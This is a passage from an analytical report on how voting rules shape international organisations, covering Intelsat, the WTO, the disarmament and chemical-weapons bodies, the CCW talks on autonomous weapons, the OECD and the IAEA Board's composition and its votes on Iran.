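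The American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created. It began with 61 percent of the votes and also managed the system. Western Europe had 30.5 percent, and Australia, Canada and Japan shared the remaining 8.5 percent. Comsat could have decided everything alone under a simple majority of weighted votes, so the agreement required important decisions to have Comsat's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points from other members. If members still had not decided after 60 days, 8.5 extra points were enough.

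The shares explain these numbers. For the first 60 days, Comsat needed at least one European partner, because Australia, Canada and Japan together could supply only 8.5 points. After that, those three were enough. A united Europe could delay a decision for two months but not stop it, and nobody could pass one that the United States opposed.

The rule was temporary, and members negotiated a permanent one between 1969 and 1971, which came into force in February 1973. The new agreement recalculated investment shares each year from actual use of the satellites and capped any one governor's vote at 40 percent. Substantive decisions of the board needed either two thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors regardless of their shares. The second route meant that even a governor with 40 percent could not block a decision alone. Intelsat also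 had an assembly in which every government had one vote.

As other countries made more international calls, the American share fell to about a quarter by the mid-1980s and about a fifth by the end of the 1990s. During this decline, the United States lost its power to block a two-thirds vote of the board, without any amendment. At the IMF, a similar fall led members to raise the required majority.

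### Did the rule or the market end the public mission?

Intelsat's purpose was to provide international satellite links to all areas of the world, on a commercial basis but without discrimination. It charged similar prices on busy and quiet routes, so revenue from transatlantic traffic helped pay for links to small and poor countries. This worked as long as customers on the busy routes had no alternative.

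The agreement gave Intelsat some protection by requiring members to consult it before setting up a separate international system, to avoid causing it significant economic harm. In November 1984 President Reagan decided that separate systems were in the American national interest, and regulators began to license them. PanAmSat launched the first private international satellite in 1988. That December a fibre-optic telephone cable opened across the Atlantic, able to carry far more calls than earlier cables. Both rivals could take the profitable routes and leave Intelsat with the rest.

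Congress applied the final pressure with a law of March 2000 that threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became a private company. That November the assembly approved the plan, and in July 2001 the satellites passed to a company registered in Bermuda. A small intergovernmental organisation remained to supervise the company's promise to keep serving countries that depended on it. The Luxembourg company SES bought the business in 2025.

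The voting rule was the same in 1975, when hardly anyone proposed privatisation, as in 2000, so it does not explain the timing. The United States could not have forced the change through with its votes, because amending the agreement took a two-thirds vote in the assembly, where it had one vote among more than 140. Governments then had to approve the amendment, which took either two thirds of them, holding two thirds of the investment, or 85 percent of them regardless of investment. Poor countries had enough votes in the assembly to refuse, but refusing would have left them owning part of a network that was losing its best customers and might lose access to its largest market.

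Inmarsat, a satellite body that served ships and also weighted votes by use, became a company in 1999. Intersputnik, the Soviet-led rival with one vote per state, faced the same technology and is still an intergovernmental organisation, although it moved into commercial ventures. Equal votes may have slowed privatisation, but Intersputnik's main backer also had no comparable wish to sell it, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the voting rule.

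The weights may have had a more indirect effect. By the 1990s many of the telephone monopolies that invested in Intelsat had become private companies, and some had also invested in the new cables. Because votes followed use, those companies held much of the power on the board. Their governments had changed what these companies wanted, and weighting votes by use meant the change quickly affected the board's decisions. Market competition still seems the main cause, with American policy opening the market and then setting the deadline.

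### Why one set of weights moved faster

The simplest reason that Intelsat's voting weights moved faster than the IMF's is that its agreement updated the shares every year, while IMF members need 85 percent of the votes to change theirs. This does not explain why the United States accepted automatic updating in Intelsat but has kept a veto over changes at the IMF.

Phillip Lipscy argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) that influence in an institution adjusts quickly where dissatisfied members have good alternatives, because their threat to leave is credible. Where an institution is hard to replace, members who have grown stronger are stuck with their old voting shares for longer. His main test compares the IMF with the World Bank, which have almost the same members and similar rules. Countries can get development loans from many regional banks and national agencies, but few lenders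 can rescue a government in a currency crisis. As he expected, voting shares at the World Bank followed changes in economic weight more closely than those at the IMF.

The same argument fits Intelsat reasonably well. European governments were working on their own satellites and rockets by the end of the 1960s, and the United States wanted one global system, so it had reason to trade votes for their participation. But their alternative was still weak. The United States agreed to launch the Franco-German satellite Symphonie in 1974 only if its owners did not use it commercially. The threat of exit became much stronger once Europe had its Ariane rocket and private operators could order satellites, but by then the annual recalculation was already shifting the votes.

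Alternatives give members a stronger claim to more votes, but they also let customers leave, a problem that adjusting votes faster cannot fix. Intelsat could not keep its shared prices once customers could leave. At the IMF, the lack of alternatives has kept both the old vote shares and the institution in place. China has built some alternatives, including currency swap lines between its central bank and those of many borrowers. So far these have not brought it a larger share of IMF votes, and the next realignment still needs American consent.

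## Consensus, with and without a vote to fall back on

The IMF's directors seldom vote, but they could. Delegates to some other bodies don't have that option, so a proposal fails if one member objects and won't give way. If the model of the cable body is right, this kind of consensus should keep the mission from changing.

### How a meeting reaches consensus

Consensus usually starts with a text written by the chair. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes one in the talks on autonomous weapons, where the Dutch chair had presented and revised a "rolling text" since 2024. A paragraph stays as written unless a delegate who dislikes it persuades others to change it. When the chair thinks the text is ready, he or she asks whether anyone objects, pauses and brings down the gavel.

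Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, silence counts as assent, and only a member present at the meeting can object. This favours governments that can staff every meeting. A Geneva mission with three diplomats can't follow several negotiations at once, and it may first see a clause it dislikes after everyone else has accepted it.

A state can object alone, but everyone present will know who stopped the deal, and governments that wanted it may hold this against the state when they next discuss aid or trade. Small states probably let some texts pass that they would have opposed in a secret ballot.

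A chair can also decide that one objection isn't enough to block consensus. At the UN climate conference in Cancún in 2010, Bolivia objected to the final agreements. The chair, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, noted the objection, said that consensus did not mean unanimity, and declared the agreements adopted. Governments have never agreed on a voting rule for the climate talks, so Bolivia couldn't demand a vote. A chair would probably not override an objection from the United States or China.

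### Bargaining in the shadow of a vote

Lockwood Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, argues that whichever side expects to lose under a charter's voting rule will want the charter to include a consensus procedure as well. Rich states would most like votes weighted in their favour. Developing countries can't realistically expect weights that favour them, so they push for equal votes, which let them win by numbers. Each side prefers consensus to the other's rule, so consensus is an obvious compromise.

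She tested this on the original charters of organisations created after 1943. Of these, 68 require unanimity or strict consensus and provide no other way to decide. Another 102 have some other voting rule, and 18 of those also have a written consensus procedure, including the IMF, the World Bank, Intelsat and the WTO. Major powers helped found 78 percent of the 18, compared with 59 percent of the rest. The difference is in the direction she expected, but with so few cases it could be chance.

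The UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which began in 1973, shows the bargain more clearly. Developing countries made up well over two thirds of the participants and wanted majority voting. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Economic Community refused to negotiate on those terms, and a law of the sea without the main naval and mining powers would have been of little use. In 1974 the delegates agreed not to vote on substance until they had exhausted all efforts at consensus. They needed a two-thirds vote to end those efforts before they could vote on the text.

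The delegates negotiated in this way for eight years. In April 1982 the United States, now under President Reagan, rejected the rules for deep-seabed mining and asked for a vote. It lost by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. But most industrial countries then stayed out of the convention, and in 1994 governments rewrote the mining rules to bring them in, giving up part of what the majority had won. The rewritten rules include the Seabed Authority's blocking chambers. The United States still hasn't joined the convention.

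A majority may also accept consensus in return for something else. Lockwood Payton thinks such deals are easier without a roll call, since no government has to go on record as changing its position. She infers a deal when members reach consensus despite a deep split between blocs, though she concedes that nobody can observe these deals directly. The losing side could also have stayed silent because it was tired or didn't care much.

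### How strong states steer trade talks

GATT's members had largely stopped voting by about 1960, and members of the WTO, which replaced GATT in 1995, also rarely vote. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), by the American legal scholar Richard Steinberg, examines how the United States and the European Community got so much of what they wanted under a consensus rule that gives every member a veto.

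Steinberg argues that powerful states controlled the text. Proposals typically began in Washington and Brussels, then went to a "green room" meeting of twenty to thirty-five invited governments. The full membership saw a nearly finished package, and a small country had to choose between accepting all of it and wrecking years of work. Steinberg thinks powerful states put up with this procedure, instead of demanding weighted votes, because they learn from it what others will tolerate and because it makes the result look legitimate.

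Weak states had the most influence at the start of a negotiation. Lockwood Payton recounts how five developing countries and middle powers held up the launch of the Uruguay Round in the 1980s until the largest traders revised its terms. At the end of the round, many developing countries disliked the new agreement on patents and copyright and could have refused it while keeping their existing rights under GATT. The United States and the European Community removed that option by joining the WTO and withdrawing from the old GATT. Any country that stayed behind would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets, so nearly all of them accepted the whole package. Consensus, backed by a threat to leave, expanded the trade system's mission from tariffs to intellectual property and services.

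Steinberg's account fits the Uruguay Round better than what followed. The United States and Europe wrote a joint text on farm trade for the WTO's 2003 meeting in Cancún, and developing countries refused it. For months in 2014, India held up an agreement on customs procedures until it got assurances about its food stockpiles. Consensus still serves a strong state that wants to block a decision. Under the WTO's dispute rules, members appoint appeal judges by consensus with no vote to fall back on, and from 2017 the United States blocked every appointment. By December 2019 only one judge remained, too few to hear a case.

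### Bodies that cannot vote

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) was one of the first UN bodies to regularly make decisions by consensus. The Soviet Union had boycotted its predecessor because Western states had most of the seats. In 1962 the chairman announced that members would aim to reach agreement without voting, so neither superpower could outvote the other.

The committee then produced five treaties in twelve years. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon. Agreements followed on rescuing astronauts, liability for damage and registering satellites. The last treaty, the Moon Agreement of 1979, was partly a failure because fewer than twenty states have joined it, not including the United States, Russia or China. The committee has produced no treaties since.

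The consensus rule can't explain the change by itself, because it was the same in 1967 as in 1987. In the 1960s only two states had large space programmes, and once they agreed, few others had reason to object. The committee had 24 members in 1959 and now has more than 100, many with satellites or space companies of their own. The leading space powers have also lost interest in binding rules. The committee still works on the same subject and writes voluntary guidelines, including a set in 2019 on keeping orbits usable, but it has stopped using its most important power, which is to draft binding rules.

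Members broke the pattern once by taking a dispute from the committee to a vote in the General Assembly. Developing countries and the Soviet bloc wanted to require a state to get another country's consent before broadcasting satellite television into it. The committee couldn't agree, so in 1982 the General Assembly adopted principles on the subject by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan voted against them, and the principles had little effect on broadcasters.

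The Conference on Disarmament, a forum of 65 states in Geneva, has a stricter rule. It needs consensus for every decision, including the programme of work it must adopt each year before negotiations can start. The conference and its predecessors negotiated the main treaties on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It has not negotiated another treaty since the nuclear test ban in 1996.

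For years the obstacle was a dispute between China, which wanted talks on weapons in space, and the United States, which didn't. In 2009 the members adopted a programme that included work on a ban on making fissile material for weapons. Pakistan then blocked the arrangements for starting work, because such a ban would have left India with the larger stockpile. Changing the consensus rule also takes consensus, so Barbera and Jackson would call the arrangement stable. The Conference has neglected its mission, in the sense used earlier, for three decades, although its members never decided to do so.

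Some governments may prefer the deadlock, because a nuclear power that doesn't want to negotiate can let Pakistan take the blame. The consensus rule may therefore be preventing less than it appears to.

### Taking the treaty to the General Assembly

Governments have used the General Assembly to get around a veto on three arms treaties, though by different routes.

| Treaty | What happened under consensus | Vote | Main states outside |
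|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | India blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996 | 158 to 3, with 5 abstentions, in the Assembly, September 1996 | India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; the United States and China have not ratified; Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference in March 2013 | 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions, in the Assembly, April 2013 | Russia and India; the United States signed but did not ratify |
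| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | The Conference on Disarmament never began talks on it | 122 to 1, with 1 abstention, at a conference called by the Assembly, July 2017 | All nine nuclear-armed states and every NATO member |

A veto can survive a change of forum, as it did with the test ban treaty. Its negotiators had written that the treaty would take effect only after 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India, ratified it. The Assembly could open the text for signature but did not remove that condition, so the treaty is still not in force. It has still had some effect. Governments built a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions, and only North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in the quarter century after India and Pakistan's 1998 tests.

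The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons, needed only fifty ratifications and took effect in 2014. The United States had insisted in 2009 that the conference work by consensus, but it voted for the treaty after other states blocked consensus. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, so a state that abstains can still join later.

Supporters of the nuclear weapons ban went furthest, planning from the start to negotiate without the nuclear-armed states in the hope of stigmatising the weapons over time. The treaty took effect in 2021 and has not removed any warheads. Whether that counts as failure depends on how long the stigma is given to work, but there would have been no treaty under a consensus rule.

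### Autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 framework treaty to which members can add protocols on particular weapons. Its members work by consensus. Since 2014 they have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Løvold (2026) points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that their most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, dates from 2003. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his criticism of the consensus rule is not neutral.

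In 2023 the members told a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. By September 2025, 42 countries thought the chair's rolling text was good enough to begin negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that all 128 members agreed in September 2026 on a text defining the weapons, though a definition does not commit them to giving the weapons up.

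The harder decision came at the review conference in Geneva that November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations, with a draft protocol ready in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the responsible committee, offered a slower version with a "draft protocol" by 2028. The word "protocol" mattered because a protocol to the convention would bind the states that accept it.

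The proposed treaty mandate did not survive. Early on Saturday 21 November, after talking through the night, the members gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an international instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that they put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents. It quotes a diplomat who said that the military powers had imposed many obstacles to a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility".

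Reactions to the result varied with what people had hoped for. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the talks, called it a significant step forward in a release that Ziegler (2026) reposted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, welcomed the agreement but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding deal in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

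A two-thirds rule would probably have changed the outcome. Two thirds of 128 is 86, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That margin of 12 leaves room for a few states that don't belong to the convention or would have wavered. But a majority could only have started the negotiations, and the United States and Russia could still have refused to accept the resulting treaty.

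Meanwhile, the General Assembly has passed several resolutions on the same subject. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold informal consultations in New York. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. On 29 October 2026, Løvold reports, 163 countries in the Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States and Israel joined those three in opposing it, and nine countries abstained. Support for a treaty is lower than this number suggests, because "an instrument" could also be voluntary.

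The resolution also kept the negotiations in Geneva. Supporters of a treaty could try to move them, as governments did after disappointing CCW talks on landmines and cluster bombs, when they wrote treaties at their own conferences in 1997 and 2008. The largest military powers stayed out of both treaties, which gives supporters a reason to accept two more years of consensus. Because supporters could still leave, opponents have a reason to offer just enough progress to keep the talks where they can block them.

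### The chemical weapons vote of 2018

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its 193 member states have destroyed their chemical weapons and investigates reports of the use of such weapons. Its members are supposed to decide matters of substance by consensus. If they can't, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and tries to broker a deal. After that, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting can decide.

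Until 2018 the OPCW's investigators could find that someone had used a chemical weapon but did not say who. A separate team, which the Security Council created in 2015, had named the Syrian government and others as responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of that team's mandate in late 2017. The following March a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain called a special session of the OPCW's members and proposed that the organisation's own staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks.

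On 27 June 2018 the members approved the proposal by 82 votes to 24. It needed 71 of the 106 votes cast. The 82 supporters were well under half of the membership, but abstentions and absences didn't count. The opponents would have needed another 18 votes to stop it.

Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign responsibility for an attack and that the decision gave the OPCW a power its treaty did not contain. On this view, members needed to amend the treaty to add that power, and an amendment fails if a single state votes against it. The legal argument was therefore also about the voting rule, since Russia could block an amendment but not an ordinary decision.

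Britain and its allies replied that the treaty makes the members' conference responsible for overseeing compliance. They also argued that identifying an attacker is a finding of fact, which leaves any punishment to governments or the Security Council. The treaty's text partly supports them, because its annex on inspections already required investigators to report any information that might help identify the origin of a weapon. But naming a government goes further than reporting such information, and the OPCW had worked for two decades without doing it. The vote widened the OPCW's powers without an amendment, so it fits this report's definition of mission drift, even if the interpretation of the treaty behind it was lawful.

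Russia and China remained opposed, and that November members had to vote again, 99 to 27, to pass a budget that funded the new work. In April 2020 the new team concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks three years earlier. A year later the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights.

Much the same question had come up under two voting rules within a year. Russia's veto in the Security Council ended the work, and the OPCW's fallback vote restarted it. This is unusually direct evidence that voting rules affect outcomes, although the Salisbury poisoning came between the two decisions and may have won over some governments.

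### How the OECD grew without voting

The OECD has no general majority vote to fall back on, yet its work has widened greatly. Twenty countries signed its convention in 1960 to promote growth, trade and development. Under those broad aims, its staff now compare school systems, write guidelines on corporate conduct and help governments negotiate tax rules. The work has widened partly because new tasks fit easily under a broad purpose, as they did at the ITU, and partly because the members are similar, a factor Forethought emphasises.

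The convention also makes the consensus requirement less restrictive. Decisions need the agreement of all members, but a member can abstain, in which case the decision applies only to the others. Members can also run programmes that only the participants pay for. In the cable body, the founder at 1 would oppose a training programme funded from the common budget. That founder would have much less reason to object if it could stay out and the newcomers paid for the programme themselves.

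The International Energy Agency began this way. After the 1973 oil shock, most OECD members wanted to hold emergency stocks and share oil in a crisis. France didn't want to take part, so it abstained, and the others founded the agency within the OECD in 1974. They gave it a different voting rule from the OECD's, with votes weighted partly by oil consumption. France joined in 1992. The OECD's school tests, known as PISA, also include dozens of countries that aren't members.

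The members have also loosened consensus a little. Since 2006 they have let a limited range of decisions pass with the support of 60 percent of members, unless objections come from at least three members that together pay a quarter of the main budget.

Opting out works when the programme remains useful to the countries that take part. A school test is still useful if one country skips it, but a weapons ban loses much of its value when states opt out, because its supporters mainly want to restrain the states that would refuse. This may explain more of the difference between the OECD and the Conference on Disarmament than their voting rules do.

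International taxation falls between the two, since one country's low rates can reduce another's revenue. The OECD opened its tax talks to non-members, and more than 130 governments agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax for large companies. Many African governments still felt that rich countries had set the agenda. In November 2023 they took the subject to the General Assembly's economic committee, which voted 125 to 48, with 9 abstentions, to start work on a UN tax convention. Most OECD members voted against.

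## The IAEA: a small board, reserved seats and two missions

Like the OPCW, the IAEA can vote when consensus fails. But a board of 35 of its roughly 180 members makes most decisions, and the IAEA's Statute reserves some board seats for states with advanced nuclear industries. In the model of the cable body, such an organisation follows the median member of its board. The IAEA, which people often cite as a model for inspecting AI, is a good test because its founders gave it two missions. It spreads civil nuclear technology, the main attraction for poorer members, and it checks that nobody uses that technology for weapons, which the nuclear powers have usually cared about more.

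### How the founders divided the seats

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953. The first American draft of its statute gave ten of the sixteen board seats to states chosen for their technology or nuclear material. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) reconstructs the bargaining from the agency's archives. Belgium argued that uranium producers deserved seats by right, since there would be no agency without them. India's delegate warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would create a "colonial situation" in the atomic age.

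The compromise was a Board of 23 members. Ten states held seats as the most advanced in nuclear technology, either in the world or in their region. Three more held seats as uranium producers or suppliers of technical assistance, and the General Conference elected the other ten. The founding rule therefore gave a majority to the 13 members with reserved seats, called designated members. The table shows their share after each later change, using Mayhew's figures. The last column shows how many votes can block a budget if every member votes.

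| Board | Designated | Elected | Designated share | Votes to block a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 57% | 8 |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 52% | 9 |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 35% | 12 |
| Since 1984 | 13 | 22 | 37% | 12 |
| 1999 amendment, not in force | 18 | 25 | 42% | 15 |

### Who can block what

When all 35 members vote, passing an ordinary decision takes 18 votes and setting the size of the budget takes 24. The 22 elected members can therefore win an ordinary vote without any designated member, but they are two votes short of passing a budget. The 13 designated members can block a budget with one vote to spare, but they need the votes of at least five elected members to pass anything. Any 12 members can prevent the Board from meeting by staying away, because its quorum is two thirds.

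Forethought notes that the Board also needs a two-thirds majority to choose the Director General, who heads the staff. In July 2009 the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano, whom most industrial states supported, beat South Africa's Abdul Minty by 23 votes to 11, with one member abstaining. If that member had voted for Minty, Amano would have been one vote short of two thirds.

If 180 members vote in the General Conference, 61 can block an amendment or any other decision that needs two thirds. But the Conference has much less control over the IAEA's programme than the UN General Assembly has over the UN's. Under the IAEA Statute, the Conference can approve the Board's budget or send it back with recommendations, but it can't write a different one. On most other matters, it can only make recommendations to the Board or ask for reports.

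The Conference can still disrupt the Agency's work. In 1982, a year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials by 41 votes to 39. The United States walked out and suspended its participation in the Agency for several months.

The reserved seats are also less secure than permanent seats on the UN Security Council, because the Statute doesn't name the countries that hold them. The outgoing Board decides by ordinary majority which states are the most advanced. It has usually chosen the same ones, and in 1969 the American delegate spoke of "11 de facto permanent members". But in 1977, because of apartheid, a majority gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had the more advanced nuclear industry.

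### The fuel supplier that never was

The Statute puts promoting atomic energy first. The Agency is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure "so far as it is able" that its help serves no military purpose. Its safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check where nuclear material goes, apply only to the Agency's own projects and to activities that states ask it to safeguard.

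The founders expected many such projects. They planned for members to hand over nuclear material, which the Agency would store in its own depots and supply to others on condition of inspections. The Statute even specifies that "staff" includes guards. But uranium turned out to be plentiful, and the United States and the Soviet Union preferred to supply their partners directly. The Agency brokered a few small deals and otherwise neglected this part of its mission. It acquired its own reserve of reactor fuel only in 2019, at a site in Kazakhstan, funded by voluntary contributions.

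The Agency had few projects of its own, so it had little to inspect. In 1961, the Board adopted its first safeguards rules over objections from the Soviet Union and India. The rules covered only small reactors, and inspections began the next year at a few research sites. The Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1963, and by 1968 the Board had extended the rules to large reactors and fuel plants. Most of the Agency's early work was training, scientific exchange, and the use of radioactive materials in medicine and farming.

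### A treaty made elsewhere

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force from 1970, turned inspection into a worldwide task. Every party to the treaty without nuclear weapons had to accept Agency safeguards on all its nuclear material. The Agency's Statute already allowed it to apply safeguards to any multilateral arrangement at the parties' request, so governments were able to make this change through a treaty outside the Agency, without amending the Statute.

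The new mission then helped change the Board. In 1968 a UN conference of states without nuclear weapons asked for a more representative Board because of the Agency's new responsibilities. After two years of argument, the Board sent five competing proposals to the General Conference without recommending any. Members approved the proposal with the most Western support by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions, and it took effect in 1973. Mayhew's history shows that the Soviet bloc had wanted a smaller Board. Elected members, many of them developing countries whose main interest was technical help, now held almost two thirds of the seats.

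After 1973, safeguards took a growing share of the assessed budget, which all members must pay. If the mission followed the Board's median member, safeguards should have declined relative to technical help. The figures below are approximate. The last column shows the voluntary funding target for technical cooperation, the Agency's name for its aid to members. Donors do not always meet this target.

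| Year | Safeguards as a share of the assessed budget | Voluntary target for technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | A tenth | $2 million |
| 1980 | A quarter | $10.5 million |
| 1990 | A third | $45.5 million |
| Early 2020s | Just under two fifths | About €90 million |

The assessed budget also pays for promotion. About another fifth of it now goes to work on nuclear power, food, health and science.

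The Statute's article on finance separates assessed from voluntary money. It classes inspections as an administrative expense, which the Board divides among the members. Users' charges and voluntary contributions are meant to pay for the materials, equipment and services that projects need. So a state that dislikes inspections still has to help pay for them, while a rich state can decide each year how much aid to give. Developing countries have long asked for technical cooperation funding as predictable as the money for safeguards, but the main contributors have preferred to keep it voluntary.

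The two-thirds rule for the budget gives each side a reason to bargain. In 2003, after almost two decades of barely any real growth in the assessed budget, the Board approved an increase, mostly for safeguards, and raised the targets for technical cooperation. Developing countries had the votes to block the budget increase, and rich countries would have to pay for most of the technical cooperation. But the equal growth that developing countries wanted is hard to guarantee, because contributions toward the technical cooperation targets are voluntary.

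### Iraq, the Additional Protocol and nuclear security

Under the NPT rules, inspectors mainly checked that the material a state had declared was still where it was supposed to be. Iraq passed these checks throughout the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors acting for the Security Council found that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site the Agency regularly visited.

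The Board responded first with the powers it already had. In 1992 it reaffirmed the Agency's right to request special inspections of undeclared sites and required states to report new facilities earlier. When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the Board reported the country to the Security Council. In 1995 the Board approved further measures that the secretariat thought existing agreements allowed, such as taking dust samples inside declared plants.

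Inspectors needed new legal authority to get wider access. In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol without a vote. A state that adopts it must tell the Agency about uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts and other activities that don't involve handling declared material, and must let inspectors visit more places at short notice. But the Board could only offer the text, and each state chooses whether to accept it. More than 140 states have accepted it, but Brazil and Egypt have not. Iran applied it for two periods and stopped both times.

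Nuclear security (protecting material and facilities from thieves and terrorists) has a weaker basis in the Statute. The founders required the Agency to protect the material in its own depots against sabotage and "forcible seizure", but set no similar requirement for its members' plants. In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the Board approved a plan to help states guard their facilities. Voluntary contributions from a few rich governments covered most of the cost. The security work looks more like mission drift than the growth of safeguards does, although a later treaty on protecting nuclear material gave part of it a firmer basis.

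### Why the Board has not grown

The Agency's membership has risen from 103 in 1973 to about 180, but the Board has added only one seat. In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed five more elected seats for Africa and for the Middle East and South Asia. Britain doubted that a larger Board would be efficient, and the United States wanted technology and financial support to count alongside geography.

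Efficiency may not have been the only concern. On a Board of 39, blocking a budget would have taken 14 votes, two more than the 12 designated members had. Even a smaller expansion of two seats would have left them one vote short. Belgium told the Board in 1985 that no proposal had a chance unless it kept the "blocking third". Belgium may have meant the industrial countries more than the designated members, who included India, Brazil and the Soviet Union and did not vote as a group.

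Adding a seat for China was much easier. In 1984 the Board agreed to it "unanimously and even without any discussion". China took its seat that year, although the amendment didn't take effect until 1989, according to an IAEA leaflet. Agreement on the elected seats took until 1999, when the General Conference approved a Board of 43. The compromise would add five designated seats and only three elected ones, making the designated members' blocking third more secure.

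That amendment is still not in force. Under the Statute, two thirds of all members must accept it, usually through their parliaments. IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) lists 68 acceptances by June 2025, out of 120 needed. The Dutch government's Treaty Database has since added Niger and Senegal. The number needed rises as new states join, and it grew by 24 between 2007 and 2025, or more than one a year. Acceptances grew by only eight between 2017 and 2025, or about one a year, and at these rates the amendment will never take effect.

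The list of acceptances suggests that indifference matters more than opposition. Forty of the 68 states that have accepted are European and only eight are African, although Africa was one of the regions that pressed hardest for more seats. The United States, Russia, China and India are not on the list. Doing nothing has the same effect as voting against. At the ITU, by contrast, a state that has signed revised radio regulations and then stays silent eventually counts as having consented.

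The 1999 text sets a second condition, beyond the Statute's ordinary amendment rule. The Board must adopt a list placing every member in one of eight regions, and the Conference must confirm it, each by 90 percent of those voting. Four members can therefore block the list on a full Board, and 19 of 180 can block it in the Conference, which is about the number of Arab members in the Agency. In 1998 Kuwait wrote on their behalf that they could accept any solution that did not place Israel in the Middle East group before a comprehensive peace. When Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list existed, some said its mere existence would be politically untouchable, and others said there were several.

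Twelve states still belong to no region and so cannot stand for election to the Board. Kazakhstan, which hosts the Agency's fuel reserve, tried for three decades to join a group, and the amendment had not got it into one after 26 years. In 2025 Kazakhstan threatened to run against the Philippines for a Far East seat, and the Far East group then admitted it.

This kind of entrenchment can last without anyone defending it. The IAEA has the separate, higher threshold for rule changes that Barbera and Jackson recommend. The threshold has protected the designated members' share of the seats, but it has also blocked a change that would have increased their share and that they had accepted. Governments amended the Statute fairly quickly when the Agency was small. The first enlargement took effect within two years of the Conference's vote and the second within three.

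### The votes on Iran

In June 1970, the Board voted 13 to 8 on when to discuss the rival proposals for its own enlargement, but consensus later became the normal practice. Rediff's *India votes to refer Iran to UNSC* (2005) counts only two votes on issues in the previous two decades, both about North Korea, in 1993 and 2003. The Board has since voted often, at least on Iran. The table lists the main votes but omits several between 2009 and 2024.

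| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Finds Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| November 2022 | Criticises lack of cooperation with an investigation | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| June 2025 | Finds Iran in non-compliance again | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Calls for information on enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
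| June 2026 | Tells Iran to declare its remaining stocks | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council again | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The first tally comes from Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005), the 2022 tally from USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, and the June 2026 tally from Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026). Some rows add up to fewer than 35 because members were absent or could not vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, for example, that one member was behind on its dues in September 2026.

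Under strict consensus, one objection would have stopped each of these resolutions. A two-thirds rule would have changed no outcome if abstentions still didn't count, because even the closest votes were 19 to 3. If the rule had required two thirds of all 35 members, only the 2006 and 2022 resolutions would have passed. The way the Board counts abstentions therefore matters more here than the choice between a simple majority and two thirds. In 2011 the Board reported Syria to the Security Council with only 17 votes in favor, 6 against and 11 abstentions.

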